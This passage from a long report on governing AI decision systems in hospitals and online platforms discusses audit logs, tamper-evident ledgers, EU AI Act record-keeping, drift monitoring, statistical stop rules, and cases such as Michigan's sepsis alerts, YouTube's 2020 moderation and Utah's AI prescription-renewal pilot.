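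A deployer should keep a model's chain of thought but label it as model output, not as the reason for the decision. Barez and colleagues estimate that 14 of 35 recent medical AI papers built a central claim on chains of thought. The figure is approximate because a language model classified the papers. Buyers can make the same mistake. One speaker in *Avoiding Missteps*, the American Hospital Association's account of a panel at one of its meetings, suggests asking vendors, "Can you see the reasoning behind outputs?" A vendor could truthfully answer yes and show a chain of thought. It would be more useful to ask whether the hospital can rerun an old case with one piece of evidence removed.

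### Decision2Care: a probability for every option

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that allows such reruns. It works up emergency patients without writing any reasons. A model answers set questions, such as which disease the patient has or whether to order a particular test, by giving a probability for each option. A separate program then applies fixed rules, such as ordering a test when the probability reaches 50%. The system logs each question, the patient information available at that point, all the probabilities and the rule. It asks an average of 233 questions per patient.

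One patient had abdominal pain shortly after surgeons removed the gallbladder. From the history alone, Decision2Care gave an 89% probability to an inflamed gallbladder, even though the patient no longer had a gallbladder, and 5% to the correct diagnosis, a clot in the lungs. The probability of a clot rose to 45% after an abdominal scan and 96% after a chest scan. A reviewer can see from these probabilities both the early mistake and the result that corrected it.

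The researchers tested the system on the records of 546 past emergency admissions to one Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5% of them correctly, while three versions of another system, built on language models, scored between 86.1% and 91.7%. A hospital that chose the first system for its better records might lose up to about five percentage points of accuracy, although more than half of the gap with the two most accurate versions came from a single disease.

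Rerunning a case with some information removed gives direct evidence of what the diagnosis depended on. For 37 pancreatitis patients with results for two pancreatic enzymes, removing those results lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points. Removing any other source of information did not change accuracy.

Decision2Care was confident in 269 diagnoses, and four of them were wrong. In each of the four, its confidence had jumped after a single imaging report. One ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the system gave that diagnosis although the hospital had recorded pancreatitis. When the imaging report was left out of each case, the system reached the recorded diagnosis in three of the four.

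This is the best evidence here that a log can lead an investigator to the source of an error, but the researchers already knew which four diagnoses were wrong. On a ward, nobody would know which of the 269 to investigate. No clinician used the log to treat a patient, and the study doesn't measure how long such reviews take or whether patients benefit. The log also can't show why the model gave so much weight to one phrase in a report. But a hospital can use the log to find out that this happened, and can then require a second reading when a diagnosis depends mainly on one report.

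### A ledger that is hard to alter

A hospital or platform under investigation might be tempted to change its records. Seck's governed reasoning software, which holds some cases until a person decides, includes a ledger designed to reveal any such change. It gives each entry a fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from the content of the entry and the fingerprint of the one before:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ)

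Here cᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, ‖ means joining two texts, and SHA-256 is a standard formula whose result changes completely if the text changes at all. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches and the chain breaks at that point. The software also records which step it has chosen before taking it.

Someone who controls the whole ledger could still edit an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. The deployer can prevent this by sending the latest fingerprint each day to an outsider, such as its auditor, who keeps a copy. The chain also doesn't ensure that entries are true. Much of the ledger's content is a language model's account of its own reasoning, which may be unfaithful for the reasons above, although Seck says the ledger captures the reasoning itself.

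Seck chose his 11 test cases from 26 insurance appeals and reports that the software got ten right. His case-by-case table shows two wrong answers, so the correct score is nine out of 11. The two rival methods also score one lower than he states, at five and four, so the ranking is unchanged. Readers can find these errors only because Seck published the result of every case. A deployer should likewise keep its individual results as well as the totals.

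Seck gives more weight to another finding, that the software held both wrong answers for human review before acting on them. But the same table shows that it held seven of the 11 cases, and picking seven at random would have caught both mistakes 38% of the time. The test also had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether a person reading the ledger would have corrected the mistakes.

### Notes that software drafts

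Intermountain Health, which runs 33 hospitals in the western United States, used a tool that summarises clinical records. Its chief executive, Rob Allen, described one error in an account published by AHA. A nurse had written a note about housekeeping preparing a room for the next patient, and the tool generated a summary stating that the care team had "cleaned the patient". Allen didn't say how often such errors occur or whether this one had consequences. It could have, because a colleague who read the summary might assume that someone had washed the patient and looked for pressure sores.

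If the hospital keeps only the final text, nobody can tell later whether the nurse wrote the false statement, the software invented it or a doctor typed it. To answer that, the hospital needs four things:

- the source, which may be a nurse's note or the recording of a consultation
- the draft exactly as the software produced it, with the version number
- each edit, with the name of the person who made it and the time
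- a link from each sentence in the draft to the passage it came from

With such a link, a reader could click on "cleaned the patient" and see that the source note is about a room. But the link may also reassure readers who never click it, as citations seemed to do in the experiment on false reliance described earlier. Someone should therefore check a sample of sentences against their sources every month. Comparing many drafts can also reveal a fault that no single doctor would notice.

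Recordings of consultations are the hardest source to keep, because patients say things that don't belong in the notes. But if the hospital deletes a recording, the note can only be checked against the transcript, which software usually wrote too. A reasonable compromise is to keep the recording until the doctor has signed the note and the patient has had a few weeks to read and dispute it. After that, the hospital could keep recordings only from patients who agree to their use in checking the software.

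### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system after launch. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act provides no such list for a hospital's sepsis alert, so the hospital has to write its own.

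Deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The duty covers only logs "under their control". If the vendor stores all the logs on its own servers, a hospital may have nothing to keep, so the contract should give the hospital a complete copy in a format it can read without the vendor's software.

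Records should cover human oversight as well as software, though engineers may read these duties mainly as a software matter. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each use of the model, numbering data versions and giving every training run its own identifier. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't satisfy the Act, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which those logs don't capture. This conclusion goes further than the wording of Article 12, but it is good practical advice, since the display and human-action fields are what reveal a 42-second approval. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* also warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. The deployer needs to record the reviewer's name and authority, what prompts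 her to intervene, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Plan A probably escapes these duties, but the Digital Services Act applies to it. Except for small companies, platforms must send each statement of reasons they give a user, with personal data removed, to a public database run by the European Commission. Outsiders can use it to compare how often platforms report using automation, but not to reconstruct the coach's suspension. His entry would omit the photographs and his identity, and the law doesn't require it to include the score, the threshold or the time the specialist spent. The platform also writes the entry itself, so Plan A's log should store each entry's number beside the case to let an auditor compare what the platform published with what it did.

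The same Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors access to their data. These auditors are well placed to apply the reconstruction test because they can see data that the public database leaves out. If they read the policy and interview managers, they will learn that Plan A allows ten minutes per case, but if they also draw a random sample of suspensions, they may find approvals that took 42 seconds.

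### How long to keep the records

Keeping records for six months is too short for Plan A. European users have at least six months to complain, so a coach who complained on the last day could find the platform about to delete the evidence. An outside dispute can add months, and lawsuits last even longer. The lawsuit over Cigna's rapid denials in 2022 was still going on in August 2026.

Privacy law pulls the other way, because organisations may not keep personal data for longer than they need it. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for planning when to delete logs. A deployer that wants to keep them longer should write down why, and different records will justify different periods. For Plan A, the list might look like this:

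| Record | Keep for (invented) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of accounts that the model didn't flag | 30 days | Long enough to investigate recent misses, without a lasting list of suspicion scores |
| Flagged accounts that a specialist cleared | 30 days with the name, then only the reason | The platform can learn from the error without keeping the suspicion |
| Suspended accounts | 12 months, or until every appeal and lawsuit ends | The user and the platform both need the evidence |
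| Images that may be illegal | As long as the law requires, in a sealed store | The log holds only a reference to them |

Under the first row, if the police identify an offender after two months, the platform can no longer look up the score the model gave him at the time. But the alternative is a permanent file that rates 100 million people on how likely they are to abuse children, and a leak could ruin the lives of innocent people.

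Storing the records costs very little compared with the salaries of Plan A's 24 reviewers. At 100 bytes per account, the scores for 100 million accounts take up 10 gigabytes a month. If each of the 18,999 flagged cases needs 50 megabytes of images and text, they add just under a terabyte. The larger expense is the staff who control access to the files, delete them on time and answer requests from users and courts.

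Lawyers may still advise keeping as few records as possible, since an opponent can demand whatever exists. An organization will lose some cases because it kept good records, but those records can also help it win. A log of what each Cigna doctor opened, and for how long, could settle the argument over the 1.2-second reviews in either side's favor. Once a lawsuit is likely, deleting records can also harm the defendant more than their contents would have.

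Fear of litigation is a more serious problem when it changes how staff behave. A nurse who knows that every alert she dismisses will stay on file under her name may start to accept alerts she doubts. The hospital can reduce this pressure by logging acceptances in the same detail as dismissals, including the time she spent on each, so that accepting a wrong alert is as visible as dismissing a correct one.

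## Monitoring the system and deciding when to stop it

Under the invented Plan A, a model could pass every test at the start and still get much worse results by July, even if nobody changed the software. In summer, users post more photographs of children on beaches and at swimming competitions, which the model tends to get wrong. The audit trail would record each mistake, but somebody has to look at the records together to notice that mistakes have become more common.

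Engineers call this kind of decline drift, and *Evaluation and Monitoring* describes three ways it happens. The mix of cases can change, as with the summer photographs. The meaning of a case can change, for example when offenders adopt an innocent word as code. The data supply can also break, perhaps because an app update stops sending captions to the model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists similar examples from hospitals. A merger with rural practices can change who the patients are, a payment rule can lead doctors to record sepsis more often, and a routine update to the records software can redefine a value a model relies on.

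Many of these changes come long after launch. Yet Parker, Economou and Silcox, in *AI Governance in Health Systems*, found that US hospitals often did most of their monitoring during the pilot phase or just after it. Many of their interviewees knew this wasn't enough.

### What each measure can reveal

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input mix (languages, ages, content types, missing data) | A change in the cases, before anyone has confirmed an error | Whether the change affects accuracy |
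| Flag rate | A sudden fault or shift, within a day | Whether the extra flags are correct |
| Precision in a random audit | How often the system's actions are wrong | Missed cases, and errors that only outside evidence would expose |
| Missed cases found in a sample or reported by others | Kinds of case that the system overlooks | The total number missed, unless the sample is very large |
| Override rate | How often staff and the system disagree | Which of them is right |
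| Appeal rate and share of appeals won | Repeated mistakes that affected people notice | Mistakes that nobody appeals |
| Results by subgroup | Harm that the average hides | Anything reliable about very small groups |

The flag rate gives the fastest warning. Plan A's model flags about 633 accounts a day, and chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than 75. If it flags 900 on a Tuesday, and Tuesdays are normally like other days, something has changed, and the engineering lead can start looking for the cause weeks before an audit is complete.

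Override rates are harder to interpret. According to *Evaluation and Monitoring*, a high rate can mean that the system is inaccurate and staff have noticed, or that it is accurate but the software presents its advice badly. The deployer should audit the overridden cases to find out which is true before retraining the model, since only the interface may need fixing.

Missed cases take the most work to find. A hospital can read the records of some patients who never triggered an alert. In Plan A, where random checks of unflagged accounts find almost nobody, specialists would learn more by reviewing 1,000 accounts that scored between 0.5% and 1%, just below the threshold for any action by the platform. If the scores are calibrated, the specialists should find between five and ten offenders. If they find 30, the model has started to give low scores to offenders it used to catch. This review would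 miss offenders with scores near zero, and the platform depends on reports from users and the police to find them.

### Michigan and YouTube in 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI turned off its sepsis alerts, which came from the first version of Epic's model, three to four weeks after the first covid patient arrived. Covid-19 had changed the hospital's patient population, and fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had in the model's training data. Nurses had complained of too many alerts.

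Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. From three weeks before the first covid case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

A hospital that watched only the number of alerts would have noticed the change late. Between the week of the first case and the next week, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 11%, but daily alerts fell slightly, from 921 to 911, as hospitals emptied. A week later, the share was 15%.

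Finlayson and colleagues call Michigan's extra alerts spurious. They may be right, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and point out that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. The committee could reasonably stop the alerts without knowing whether they were spurious, because an alert that no nurse has time to answer doesn't help a patient. Neither paper examines whether sepsis went unnoticed after the alerts stopped.

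The nurses' complaints were a good way to detect only one problem. The same model had missed two thirds of Michigan's sepsis cases in 2018 and 2019, and staff can't easily complain about missed cases because no alert appears.

YouTube sent many of its reviewers home in spring 2020. Its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could either remove only what the remaining reviewers could handle or let software remove more videos without review. YouTube chose the second option and accepted lower accuracy, particularly for violent extremism and child safety.

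| YouTube in 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million (reports differ) | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | About 3% | About 3% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal and appeal counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. Removals and appeals both doubled, so the appeal rate barely changed, and anyone monitoring only that rate would have seen nothing unusual. The share of appeals that succeeded also doubled, which suggests that moderation became less accurate. However, 97% of removals were never appealed, and nobody outside YouTube knows how many of those were mistakes.

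A change in how results are counted can also look like a change in performance. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that in June 2020 the company narrowed what it counts as an appeal and corrected its reinstatement figures for late 2019. A deployer that redefines a measure should publish figures under both the old and new definitions for a few months.

Tubefilter (2020) reported that by September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". To limit the damage, YouTube had normally given uploaders no strike when software removed a video without human review, unless the company was very confident that the video broke the rules. Other deployers can also make penalties milder when a system has become less accurate but has to keep running.

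Neither account mentions an error limit set in advance. Michigan relied on its nurses and on a committee with the power to act, and YouTube made a deliberate choice for one emergency. Both organisations therefore had to decide how much error was too much while already short of staff.

### When acting on a case hides the outcome

During a silent trial, a hospital can judge its sepsis alert by counting how many flagged patients develop sepsis, but this count becomes misleading once staff act on the alerts. Suppose the system flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Nurses respond quickly, and early antibiotics prevent sepsis in ten of the 30. The records then show 20 cases, and precision appears to have dropped from 30% to 20% because the alert worked. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, the model will learn that patients like those ten are at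 low risk.

The error can also make a model look more accurate than it is. This may have happened in the live tests of Epic's second model, where alerts could prompt the orders that counted as signs of sepsis. A hospital can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

Plan A's version of the problem is especially misleading. Suppose users would normally report 1,000 of the 10,000 offenders each month, and the platform tracks the share of reported offenders that the model had already flagged. If the platform suspends 9,000 offenders because of the model before anyone reports them, only the other 1,000 can still be reported. At the same reporting rate, users report 100 of them, all of whom the model missed. The model's recall among reported offenders is zero, although it caught 90% of all offenders.

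Removing a post likewise removes evidence that could have shown the decision was wrong. According to a report carried by MyJoyOnline, Mohan said that over half of the videos YouTube removed that quarter had no views and over 80% had fewer than ten. He presented this as a success of the software, and for dangerous videos it was. But when a harmless video is removed before almost anyone has seen it, only its uploader is likely to object.

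There are three practical ways to avoid this problem. Clinicians can judge a sample of cases from the record as it stood at the time of the alert, without knowing what happened next. A hospital can introduce the alert on some randomly chosen wards before others and compare all the patients on both sets of wards. Under Plan A, the platform can't leave offenders active for comparison, but when the police identify one through other evidence, it can check what score the model gave him before the police contacted the platform.

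### A stop rule for Plan A

Suppose Plan A now includes a promise that at most 3% of suspensions will be wrongful after specialists review the model's flags. This is ambitious, because in the earlier example specialists corrected 80% of the wrong flags and 20% of suspensions were still wrongful. To reach 3%, they would have to correct about 97.5% of the wrong flags. The platform would then suspend about 8,350 accounts a month, about 250 of them wrongly.

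To check the promise, the platform draws 400 suspensions at random each month. Two specialists who took no part in the original decisions judge each one independently. The platform mixes in accounts that reviewers cleared, so that the specialists can't assume every account they see was suspended. At ten minutes per judgement, the 400 suspensions take about 133 hours a month, roughly one full-time job.

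If exactly 3% of suspensions are wrongful, the audit should find 12 on average, but chance will produce 9 in one month and 16 in another. A rule that paused the model at 13 would therefore stop it constantly for no reason. The number of errors, X, follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of finding 20 or more is:

P(X ≥ 20) = Σ C(400, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 20 to 400

Here C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose k suspensions out of 400. The result is about 2%, so a rule that pauses the model at 20 errors would raise a false alarm in about one month in 50. If the true error rate doubles to 6%, the same formula with 0.06 and 0.94 gives about 83%, which is the chance that the rule catches the increase in a given month. The chance of missing it two months in a row is about 3%.

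Smaller audits are cheaper but much weaker:

| Suspensions audited per month | Errors expected at 3% | Pause at | False alarm if the rate is 3% | Catches a rate of 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 | 20 | 2% of months | 83% of months |
| 200 | 6 | 12 | 2% of months | 54% of months |
| 100 | 3 | 7 | 3% of months | 39% of months |

If a finance director cuts the audit to 100, they might suggest keeping the limit at 5%, which would mean pausing at 5 errors. That would raise a false alarm in 18% of months, and staff would probably stop taking the rule seriously after the second or third.

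Even the full audit can miss problems. A smaller increase, from 3% to 4.5%, would trigger the rule in only about one month in three. The total can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If 5% of suspensions are in one language, the audit will include about 20 of them. With a wrongful rate of 20% in that language and 3% elsewhere, the auditors would expect about 15 errors altogether, and the model would usually keep running. The platform should audit extra cases in such languages and count them separately. The auditors also see only what is in the account. They can't know about the swimming coach's letter from his club, so the platform should also count as an error any audited suspension that an appeal later overturns.

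The platform can check the count every week and keep the false alarm rate at 2%. If it audits 100 suspensions a week and pauses as soon as it finds the month's twentieth error, it may detect a serious failure within the first two weeks. If the true error rate were 20%, the first week's audit would find about 20 errors.

The plan also has to define what a pause involves. Stopping all use of the model would leave thousands of offenders active, so during a pause Plan A might instead require two specialists to agree independently before a flag leads to a suspension. The platform's 24 reviewers could double-check only about half the flags this way, so they would start with those that have the highest scores. Some offenders would remain active for longer, and the safety committee should accept this delay in writing before launch.

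The vice-president must then pause the model when the count reaches 20, even if she believes the month was bad luck. She will sometimes be right, since a rule with a 2% monthly false alarm rate has about a one in five chance of causing at least one needless pause in a year. But if she could waive the rule whenever she had an explanation, it would not constrain her. Some events, such as a permanent ban that no specialist approved, should also trigger a pause the first time they happen.

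### Handling an incident

Monthly audits won't catch everything, so a deployer also relies on people to report what goes wrong. Hospitals have long had systems for this, but *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), explains why those systems often miss harm from AI. Patients and their families are typically among the first to notice a problem, but most don't know that software played a part, and staff don't always know either. Someone reporting a late diagnosis may therefore not mention the tool, or may blame something else. Frequent software updates can also change the risks after staff have learned what to look for.

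Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its safety report. When someone uses the flag, the usual investigation is joined by a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team, and by the tool's clinical and technical owners. They record the severity, cause and remedy, including for near misses. Complaints that aren't safety events, such as a tool fitting badly into the working day, go on a separate list.

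Using the existing form is a good idea, because busy staff are unlikely to fill in a second one. However, Joyce and colleagues don't report how many events the flag has found, and Economou works in Duke's AI evaluation programme. The flag also works only if the reporter knows that AI was involved. A hospital can find cases the reporter missed by checking every serious safety report against the AI system's log, using the patient's number and the date.

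Someone who isn't defending their own decisions has to investigate each report. The executive owner should answer questions but not lead the inquiry, since her staffing or budget decisions may have contributed to the problem. In a hospital, the patient safety team can lead. In Plan A, the board's safety committee should appoint someone from outside the vice-president's department.

Finding everyone affected is usually harder than explaining the first case. Suppose a hospital laboratory renames its lactate test on 3 March, and the sepsis model silently stops receiving the results. On 19 March, a nurse reports a patient whose sepsis the model missed. The technical owner uses the log to find the hour when lactate values stopped arriving and lists every patient the model has scored since, including those who never triggered an alert. She then reruns the model on those patients with the missing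 results restored. If 40 more would have triggered an alert, a doctor reads their records, and the hospital tells the patients whom the fault may have harmed.

An investigation works only if the records still exist. Plan A deletes the scores of unflagged accounts after 30 days, so an investigator who starts in the fifth week would find the earliest scores already deleted. The first instruction after a serious report should be to suspend routine deletion.

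Staff need another way to do the work while the investigation continues. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals write a substitute workflow before launching a tool, in case it has to go offline. For a sepsis alert, this might be a paper checklist of vital signs that nurses complete every four hours.

The conditions for a restart should be stricter than the conditions for staying in service, because the system has already failed once. For Plan A they might be these:

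- The investigator has identified the cause, and the engineering lead has corrected it.
- The new version passes all the saved test cases, including those that led to the pause.
- The platform has contacted the people it wrongly suspended and restored their accounts.
- In a fresh audit of 400 decisions, no more than 12 are wrong.
- The vice-president and the safety committee both sign.

The platform can still audit the model during a pause because the first specialist continues to record what she would have decided alone. With a limit of 12 errors, a model that still had a 6% error rate would pass the audit less than 1% of the time, compared with about 17% if the platform accepted any result below 20. A model with a 2% error rate would pass about 94% of the time, but one at exactly 3% would fail about two audits in five, so the platform needs to improve the system beyond what it originally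 promised to be confident of restarting it.

### What the AI Act and the Joint Commission expect

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The provider must then normally report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if someone has died. For AI in medical devices, the Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, since device law has its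 own system for reporting injuries.

Like the Act's other high-risk rules, these duties are not yet in force and probably won't cover Plan A. They are also weaker than they look, because a deployer must suspend a system only if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. A hospital that follows instructions with little detail and never audits its alerts may have no such reason until a patient dies. A provider's instructions should therefore specify what to measure, and a hospital should ask to see them before buying the system.

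In the United States, Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* recommends that hospitals name who monitors each tool, test it regularly, check that its data are current, build a dashboard and report adverse events to leaders and vendors. Hospitals should check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. They should also report safety events, without identifying the patient or the hospital, to an independent body that can look for patterns across institutions. Sharing these reports would help small hospitals most, since a fault that harms one patient a year in each of 50 hospitals would look like bad luck to each of them.

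The guidance remains voluntary, but hospitals can now seek a certificate based on it. The Joint Commission announced the programme on 1 June 2026, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Hospitals face a new test of artificial intelligence governance* (2026). In August, Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) reported that Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first to earn the certificate.

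The guidance doesn't set a sample size, a frequency or an error rate at which a hospital must stop using a tool, understandably, since a sepsis alert and a scheduling assistant need different limits. But a hospital could have the dashboard, the named monitor and the reporting channel and still let a failing tool run for months while its committee debated whether the figures were bad enough to stop it. Anyone who relies on the certificate should ask the hospital for each clinical tool's stop rule and the date someone last tested it.

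## Reviewing a deployment plan against the requirements

Someone outside the project should check the promises in a deployment plan before launch, because most are harder to keep than to write. The reviewer might be a hospital's AI committee, a platform's board or a state agency. Whoever reviews the plan shouldn't work for the executive owner and needs the power to refuse approval.

### From the worst case to a decision

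The reviewer should first ask what worst irreversible harm the system could cause, and how long it could continue before anyone noticed. The answers determine how much evidence she should demand. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, a law firm's advice to hospitals, sorts tools by how close they come to the patient. It calls for mandatory human review and near-real-time monitoring of tools that affect care, and for random audits of note-drafting tools, which it rates as moderate risk. This is a reasonable way to divide a reviewer's time, but it can understate a tool's risk. A patient could die if a drafted note omits a penicillin allergy and a doctor then prescribes the drug, so the reviewer should grade each tool by its worst plausible result.

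Next, the reviewer asks for evidence on each requirement. This can be an existing record or a demonstration she can watch, such as the owner halting the system on a Sunday. A promise to "monitor performance closely" doesn't count. A system that hasn't launched has no live records, but a silent trial and a few drills will produce enough evidence to judge it.

| Requirement | Evidence to demand | Sign of a hollow answer | Likely failure |
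|---|---|---|---|
| Named people | A name, a deputy and the time a halt drill took | "The governance committee is responsible" | The system runs all weekend while members try to reach each other |
| Specification | A signed version with thresholds, exclusions and the cost of errors | A statement of purpose or values | Nobody can show that a decision broke a rule |
| Validation scope | Results on the deployer's own cases, with the number of true cases in each group | One accuracy figure from the vendor | The system fails on a ward or in a language that nobody tested |
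| Override | Minutes per case, override counts and results on planted test cases | "A human is always in the loop" | Reviewers approve everything |
| Appeal | A sample notice, a deadline and the job title of the person who decides | A link to a help page | Innocent people can't present the evidence that would clear them |
| Audit trail | A random decision, reconstructed while the reviewer watches | "We log everything" | Nobody can tell the software's mistake from a person's |
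| Monitoring | The size of the audit, who judges the cases and how missed cases come to light | A picture of a dashboard | Performance declines for months |
| Stop rules | A number, a fallback and the date of the last drill | "We'll pause if concerns arise" | The committee debates while the errors continue |

The reviewer then picks one plausible wrong decision and follows it through the plan, from the error to the remedy. She asks each person involved, separately, what they would see, what they would do and whom they would call next. If the appeals team would send the problem to the engineers, and the engineers expect the policy team to handle it, nobody will fix it. She also adds up how long the steps take, because seven steps of two days each would leave a patient without medicine for two weeks.

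This exercise often reveals gaps between requirements that each look complete on their own:

- The owner can halt the system but can't open the logs, so she doesn't know when to halt it.
- The deployer tested human review at ten minutes per case, but the budget pays for three.
- The stop rule returns the work to staff who have since moved to other jobs.
- The vendor can update the model overnight, while the validation statement covers last month's version.

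Finally, the reviewer approves the plan, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. A gap should block the launch if it could allow irreversible harm or would keep people from noticing and stopping harm. Other gaps can wait for a limited trial, as long as the trial doesn't expose anyone to the untested part.

| Requirement | Blocks the launch | Can wait for a limited trial |
|---|---|---|
| Named people | No single person can halt the system | Night cover, if the system runs only by day |
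| Specification | No exclusions, or no limit on what the system may do | Examples for rare borderline cases |
| Validation scope | No test on the people the system will act on | Too few cases in a small group, which the trial leaves out |
| Override | A severe action takes effect without approval or proven precision | The number of reviewers needed at full scale |
| Appeal | No person can reverse a decision | Automatic searches for similar cases |
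| Audit trail | Inputs, version or human action missing | A convenient search tool for investigators |
| Monitoring | No independent check of decisions | A good estimate of missed cases |
| Stop rules | No limit, or no way to work without the system | A tighter limit based on the trial's results |

Each condition needs an owner and a deadline, and the trial should end automatically if the condition isn't met in time. Otherwise the deployer has little reason to meet the conditions once it has approval.

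### Plan A as first submitted

The first version of Plan A, a hypothetical deployment plan, lets the model suspend every account it flags. A trust and safety committee is responsible for the model, the platform has tested it only on English posts, and software decides appeals.

The worst irreversible action is a false report to the police. But refusing the plan outright would leave offenders active, so the reviewer has to look for a version she can approve.

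She traces the swimming coach's case. The model suspends him on a Saturday evening, and the committee doesn't meet for another 12 days. He appeals within the hour. The appeals software runs the same model on the same photographs and rejects the appeal in seconds. Nobody at the company has looked at his case, and nothing in the plan would lead anyone to.

| Point in Plan A | What the platform offers as evidence | Verdict | What would change it |
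|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension | 90% of offenders caught, 0.01% of innocent accounts flagged | Refuse | A specialist approves each suspension until precision reaches 90% |
| Committee as owner | Minutes of monthly meetings | Refuse | The vice-president for child safety owns the model and passes a halt drill |
| Testing in English only | Results on English posts | Approve for English only | A local test and a trial without suspensions in each new language |
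| Automated appeals | An average reply time of under a minute | Refuse | A specialist who is new to the case decides within 48 hours |

At Plan A's base rate, more than half of the automatically suspended users would be innocent. The committee can stay if its job is to question the vice-president. English-only testing is the one acceptable part of the plan, because the platform can restrict the model to English. An account that mixes English with another language counts as untested. Software may sort appeals and translate documents, but it shouldn't reject any appeals.

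The reviewer rejects this version and describes one that could pass, a three-month trial on 5 million adult accounts in the UK and Ireland that post only in English. At the same rates, the model would flag about 950 accounts a month, 500 of them innocent. The workload is small, but keeping one specialist on duty at all hours takes five or six people. With fewer, the model can still refer accounts at night, but nobody suspends them until morning. If specialists make as few mistakes as the platform promises, they will suspend about 420 accounts a month, and the auditors can check every suspension instead of a sample.

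The revised plan also needs the written specification, complete logs and the pause when wrongful suspensions reach 20 a month. Questions about recall, other languages and new code words can remain unanswered during the trial.

The platform will eventually ask to suspend some accounts without waiting for a specialist. The reviewer should set the test for allowing this now. She could require specialists to confirm at least 372 of 400 consecutive flags above the proposed threshold. A model with a true precision of only 90% would pass about 2% of the time, so passing would be good evidence that the model's precision is above 90%.

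### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has published enough about a real clinical plan to review it in the same way. In January 2026, the state announced that software from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions, which the law normally reserves for licensed people. Utah waived its requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

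A patient opens an account, proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that shows what pharmacies have dispensed, and she answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The software then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives the price as $4 per renewal. The worst irreversible result is that a patient dies from a drug that somebody should have stopped.

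#### The permitted drugs

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) permits 192 drugs, including blood-pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. One of the permitted drugs, a headache remedy, contains butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. Yet the state promises on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy), that the AI won't handle addictive substances.

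The list also included flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms and can cause dangerous ones. Four months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The Office also wanted the software to ask about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent clots. By November the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

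A more serious gap is missing information. Surescripts can show that a patient collected her pills, but it has no record of her kidney function or of a doctor's advice to stop taking them. The Office considered requiring Doctronic to either obtain each patient's health record or offer her a free telehealth appointment. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these, partly because the list supposedly excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But according to the same memo, kidney tests matter for metformin and liver tests for statins, and both drugs are on the list. The memo also includes a request for current laboratory values before the clot-preventing drugs are renewed.

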